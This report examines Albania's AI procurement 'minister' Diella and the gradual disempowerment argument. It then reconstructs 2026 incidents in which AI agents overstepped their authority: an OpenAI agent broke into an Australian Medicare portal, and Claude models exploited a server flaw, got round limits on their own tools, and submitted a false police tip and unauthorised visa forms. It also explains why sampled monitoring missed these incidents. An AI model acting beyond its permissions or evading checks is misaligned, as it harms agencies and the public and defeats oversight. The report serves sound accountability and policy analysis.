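SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, is investigating AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, over suspected tender-rigging and activity as part of a structured criminal group. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, prosecutors suspect that the criteria for several high-value purchases favoured certain companies. Karçanaj was at first under house arrest, as Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* notes, and now has to report to prosecutors. She did so on 12 October 2026, the latest known step in the case. No court appears to have convicted anyone in it.

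The suspicions are about how the agency bought things, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with Diella. They still matter for the plan because whoever maintains a shared scoring system can influence every tender that uses it. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, warns that putting such software in charge of procurement opens the way to corruption on a new scale. Someone who can secretly edit the scoring instructions might get dozens of contracts, rather than the one they would get by bribing an evaluation committee. But an auditor can examine one system's instructions and logs more easily than the private conversations of several hundred committees. So far nobody outside the agency can see the instructions, and which effect is larger depends mostly on whether that changes.

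Albania is meanwhile prosecuting human officials for corruption in public procurement. In July 2026 a court convicted six Divjakë municipal officials of violating the equality of bidders. Each received a suspended eight-month sentence and 120 hours of community service, and three were barred from public office for five years, according to Albanian Daily News' *Six Divjakë Municipality Officials Convicted in Public Procurement Case* (2026). In November SPAK sent a former deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, and 27 others for trial over ten tenders. Prosecutors put the damage to the state budget at more than 5 billion lek, or roughly €50 million, according to BalkanWeb's *Dërgoi për gjykim Belinda Ballukun dhe 27 të pandehurit e tjerë*.

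These cases show that the criminal court still acts as a check on procurement, but it does so by holding people responsible. If software had drafted unfair criteria in Divjakë, prosecutors would have had to prove that some official knew the criteria were unfair and wanted them that way. An official who had accepted the draft along with forty others that month would have a reasonable defence.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

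Diella did nothing to obtain its title, and the title came with no power, so Diella is a poor example of an AI system seizing control. It does fit the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humans could lose control of their societies without any AI system plotting to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of deliberate controls such as elections, and partly because institutions need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can refuse to cooperate, and a government that ignores them entirely has trouble functioning. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, each institution has good reasons to use it, and those that hold back fall behind competitors. The state's need for its citizens can shrink even if elections and laws stay the same. Companies that gain wealth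 by replacing workers can also use that wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent and catastrophic.

The bus committee might begin by reading every bid and treating the software's scores as a second opinion. Companies might then start using AI to write their bids, which would become longer and more numerous. Suppose a committee of three handles 40 tenders a month, each with ten bids of 200 pages. At two minutes a page, reading all 80,000 pages would take about 2,670 hours, and three full-time officials have about 480. Since they could read less than a fifth of the pages, they might read only the two leading bids for each tender, and later only the summaries. The municipality might then see no need to replace a member who retires, and after ten years nobody working there would ever have scored a tender without help.

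The committee still signs its evaluation, the mayor still signs the contract and the court still hears appeals. Nobody has broken a rule or handed over any legal power, and each step was a sensible response to the workload. The reviewers who hear appeals would face the same volume of paperwork and might well use the same software.

This sequence is more convincing than the claim that its result would be permanent. A town that wanted its purchasing back could hire and train people, and put up with slow tenders for a year or two. The change would be permanent only if many institutions came to depend on the software at once, including those that would have to reverse it. Procurement in a country of under three million people can illustrate how such dependence develops, but it is little evidence about whether it would last.

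### Whether officials could overrule it

Officials can still overrule the software or replace it. Rama, who is responsible for Diella's functioning, could abandon it tomorrow, and so could a successor. No contract depends on it. Long before AI existed, ministers relied on civil servants and signed papers they had not read, and few people would say that the civil servants had therefore taken over the state.

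That comparison is partly fair. A minister who doubts a civil servant's advice can question them and ask a colleague for another opinion. Civil servants can object, resign or go to the press, and they are less prone to the shared mistakes that Zucca feared from companies running the same model. But they can also take bribes, as the Divjakë case shows, and Albania's record gives it better reason than most countries to try something else.

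Evidence from Poland supports both sides. From 2014 Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, and that some lacked the time or feared their supervisors' reaction. The clerks' approval was therefore largely nominal. Yet the state could still remove the program, and it did so in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal had objected to the legal basis.

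Albanian officials may have a reason not to overrule the software. If prosecutors ask questions, an official who accepted its ranking can point to it, while one who moved a company from second place to first will have to explain why, in a country where courts convict people for treating bidders unequally. The more vigorously SPAK pursues corruption, the safer it becomes for officials to agree with the software, even when it is wrong. Requiring officials to also give written reasons for *accepting* a close result would reduce this imbalance, but it would slow decisions down somewhat.

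Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, but membership might not ensure that people review Diella's decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and DW assumes that a system like Diella would be classed as one, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention procurement. Even if the Act did require oversight, an official could satisfy a loosely written rule by signing off on decisions without reading the bids.

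A count of how often officials overrule the software would be useful but ambiguous. If they changed none of 500 rankings, the software might be excellent or the officials might not be checking the rankings. Auditors could find out which by planting errors. If they altered 40 scores over a year, correcting each one before the contract was signed, and the committees noticed six, the committees would have missed 85 per cent of the planted errors. Auditors could also have a second committee score a sample of bids without seeing the software's results, which would show whether people reach different conclusions on their own.

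The government's power to replace the system needs its own test. A municipality could run every tenth tender entirely by hand, and the government could periodically switch the software off for a month. Officials could credibly threaten to drop the system or its supplier if purchasing slowed but continued during these tests. But if schools went without buses, the prime minister would have much less practical power to abolish the virtual minister than the decree suggests, despite having the legal right to do so. Albania could start these tests with the first tender the new system handles, while the government still employs people who know how to do the work.

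## Unauthorised actions by AI agents on government websites in 2026

Albania's government invited Diella into its procurement system, but in 2026 other AI agents acted on government websites without permission, and the companies running them took weeks or months to notice. In the two best-documented groups of incidents, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal and Anthropic models submitted false information to American authorities.

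### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which provides figures on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare service, run by another agency, Services Australia.

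An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

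The direct harm therefore seems small, though this judgement relies heavily on OpenAI's review of its own agent. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised.

An agent asked to research medical spending has authority to read published statistics. OpenAI could not have authorised access to the other files, because they belonged to Services Australia. The switch from one agency to another also fits a pattern that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in cybersecurity tests, where agents that cannot complete a task often look for another way and become more likely to act outside the task's limits.

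### The murder tip and the visa applications

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the agencies, partly at their request, and said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

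More detail became public about two of the cases. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about a killing. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took up little of detectives' time. The police still objected that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the headline of Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

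In the other case, an Anthropic model submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. An official said that the department processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). This may be the incident Anderson mentions, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government site instead of stopping before submission. If so, the model had permission to fill in the forms but not to submit them.

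The Philadelphia case is less clear-cut, because the literal instruction arguably covered sending a tip. It is an extreme example of the under-specified instructions that worry both lawyers and computer scientists. But Anthropic had no right to send the police a false tip, so it could not have given Claude that right. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence for a person to pretend to have information about a crime when they know they have none. That law is hard to apply here, since presumably nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it.

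### What the agents gained

None of these reports describes an agent gaining lasting control of anything. The Medicare agent obtained some files but, according to OpenAI, had no continuing access to the portal. The Anthropic models obtained some data without the required token or payment. No agent is reported to have acquired a bank account, a company, a visa or a computer of its own.

The reports also do not show agents seeking such things. The agents were pursuing the tasks their developers had set, or something close to them. The incidents are good evidence that agents exceed their authority in ordinary work, but weak evidence about whether they could build up resources. The incidents may be a poor sample, however, because most are ones that two companies found in their own records and chose to disclose.

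### Detection and notification

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July | One in May, 19 in August |
| Developer found out | By 12 August | Apparently late September | Late September |
| Developer told the agency concerned | 10 September | 7 October | 8 October |
| Public learned of it | By 24 September | 9 October | 9 October |
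| Time from action to notification | 83 days | 81 days | More than four months for the first, 38 to 68 days for the rest |

The developers, not the agencies, identified all three cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Anthropic found its cases in a review that began in July, according to Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

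In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least another 29 before it told Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public at 2.42am on a Thursday. Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep and confirmed the vulnerability the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of it nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*). His complaint was reasonable, but his own government was responsible for most of the last nine days. OpenAI's email also described a "security vulnerability", which may have looked like a routine bug report.

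Anthropic's August post helps to explain why detection was slow. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A developer that reviews 5 per cent of transcripts has a 95 per cent chance of missing an incident that happens in a single run. If the same thing happens in 20 runs, the chance of missing all of them falls to 36 per cent, even if the reviewer recognises the problem in every transcript it checks.

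By the end of August, Anthropic had already searched recent transcripts for models that broke out of a sealed test environment or exploited a badly configured one, but it had searched only tests of unreleased models. The search would probably have missed Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale since October 2025 and was using a website that anyone could visit.

### What a public form checks

Web forms mostly check what was entered, not who entered it. The server confirms that the required fields are filled in and that the email address has a valid format. Many sites add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, or limit how many forms one internet address can send. Some email the sender a confirmation link. These checks were designed to stop crude programs that send thousands of forms. An agent that opens one page in an ordinary browser and types plausible answers looks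 much like a member of the public.

Stricter filters would also block some people. If 50,000 people a month apply for a benefit online and a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, 500 people a month are refused a service they may be legally entitled to. Filters are especially likely to block people who use screen readers or navigate by keyboard, because they interact with websites differently from most users. Amazon could block Meta's shopping agent and accept some lost sales, but people turned away by a government agency usually cannot get the service elsewhere.

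Police also have a reason to ask for little identifying information, because some witnesses will come forward only if they can stay anonymous. Requiring proof of identity would have stopped the false tip, but it would also have stopped an unknown number of true ones.

A weak check on a form matters less if a stronger one follows. A visa applicant has to certify the answers under penalty of perjury, pay a fee and usually attend an interview, where an official takes fingerprints. Twenty applications from software could have wasted staff time but could hardly have produced a visa. A tip likewise has no effect until an officer acts on it. Forms that take effect with little human review are more worrying. Delaware's filing office, for example, accepted LoPucki's corporation, which had no board, because the paperwork was in order.

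### Logins, and tracing an agent to its principal

A login shows more about the sender than an open form does, but mainly that they have a valid credential. A correct password shows only that the sender knows it. A passkey, which replaces the password with a secret key kept on the user's device, is much harder to steal. Breaches involving Australian health records fell after the adoption of passkeys, according to Biometric Update.

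Neither shows who is acting after the login. If Dana signs in to a city website and lets her agent renew the bicycle company's business licence, the site records only Dana. A login also protects only the pages behind it, and only if the site's software works properly. The Medicare agent had no account that Services Australia could close, so the agency had to repair the portal.

An agency that wants to find a sender who did not log in has to start from its server records, which typically contain an internet address, a time and a label for the browser. If the agent ran on a rented server, the address leads to a cloud provider, which knows who rented the server but will usually want a legal order before naming the customer. The customer might be an AI company running thousands of agents at once, which would then have to find the right one in its own logs. Few agencies would go to this trouble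 over one tip marked as spam.

Registers of AI agents could help agencies identify who is responsible sooner if agents identified themselves, though an agent breaking into a portal might well not. In these cases the agencies learned who was responsible because OpenAI and Anthropic told them. An agent whose owner kept no logs, or no longer existed, would leave the same entries on the server, but the police would not get a letter like the one sent here after 81 days.

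### How the companies and governments responded

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported the change on 11 October, and Anthropic does not appear to have reversed it. The suspension should prevent a repeat of the Philadelphia tip, but it does not cover customers' agents or all of Anthropic's own use of Claude. It also makes the tests less realistic, a weakness they now share with RepliBench, which uses imitation banks and cloud providers. Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, is not yet adequate for web search and computer use.

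In August, before these cases came to light, Anthropic had added software that watches evaluations in real time. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This could well catch something like the Medicare breach. It would be less likely to catch a politely worded false tip, because submitting a form is normal web behaviour and only the content was wrong. Anthropic also asks outside testers to state explicitly what a model may and may not do. An instruction not to submit anything would have been an easy precaution in July, although an agent might still have ignored it.

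In its email of 10 September, OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia's security teams and provide supporting evidence, according to Information Age. By then it was too late to stop the Medicare agent, which had finished weeks before anyone at OpenAI is known to have noticed.

In the United States, no legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents as of September, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found that its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

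Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Official advice already covered much of the problem. ASD (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommended on 24 July that organisations isolate their AI agents, log what they do and monitor them continuously. This was five weeks after the breach and seven weeks before OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

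Lawmakers could copy the European Union's AI Act. According to Fortune, it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The Medicare breach might not have counted as serious, and an Australian version would need to make developers notify the affected agency as well as a regulator. If a 15-day limit had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Even under a two-day limit, it would not have heard until 56 days after the breach, because the limit would have started only when OpenAI knew. Requiring developers to monitor agents while the agents have internet access could save more time than any reporting deadline.
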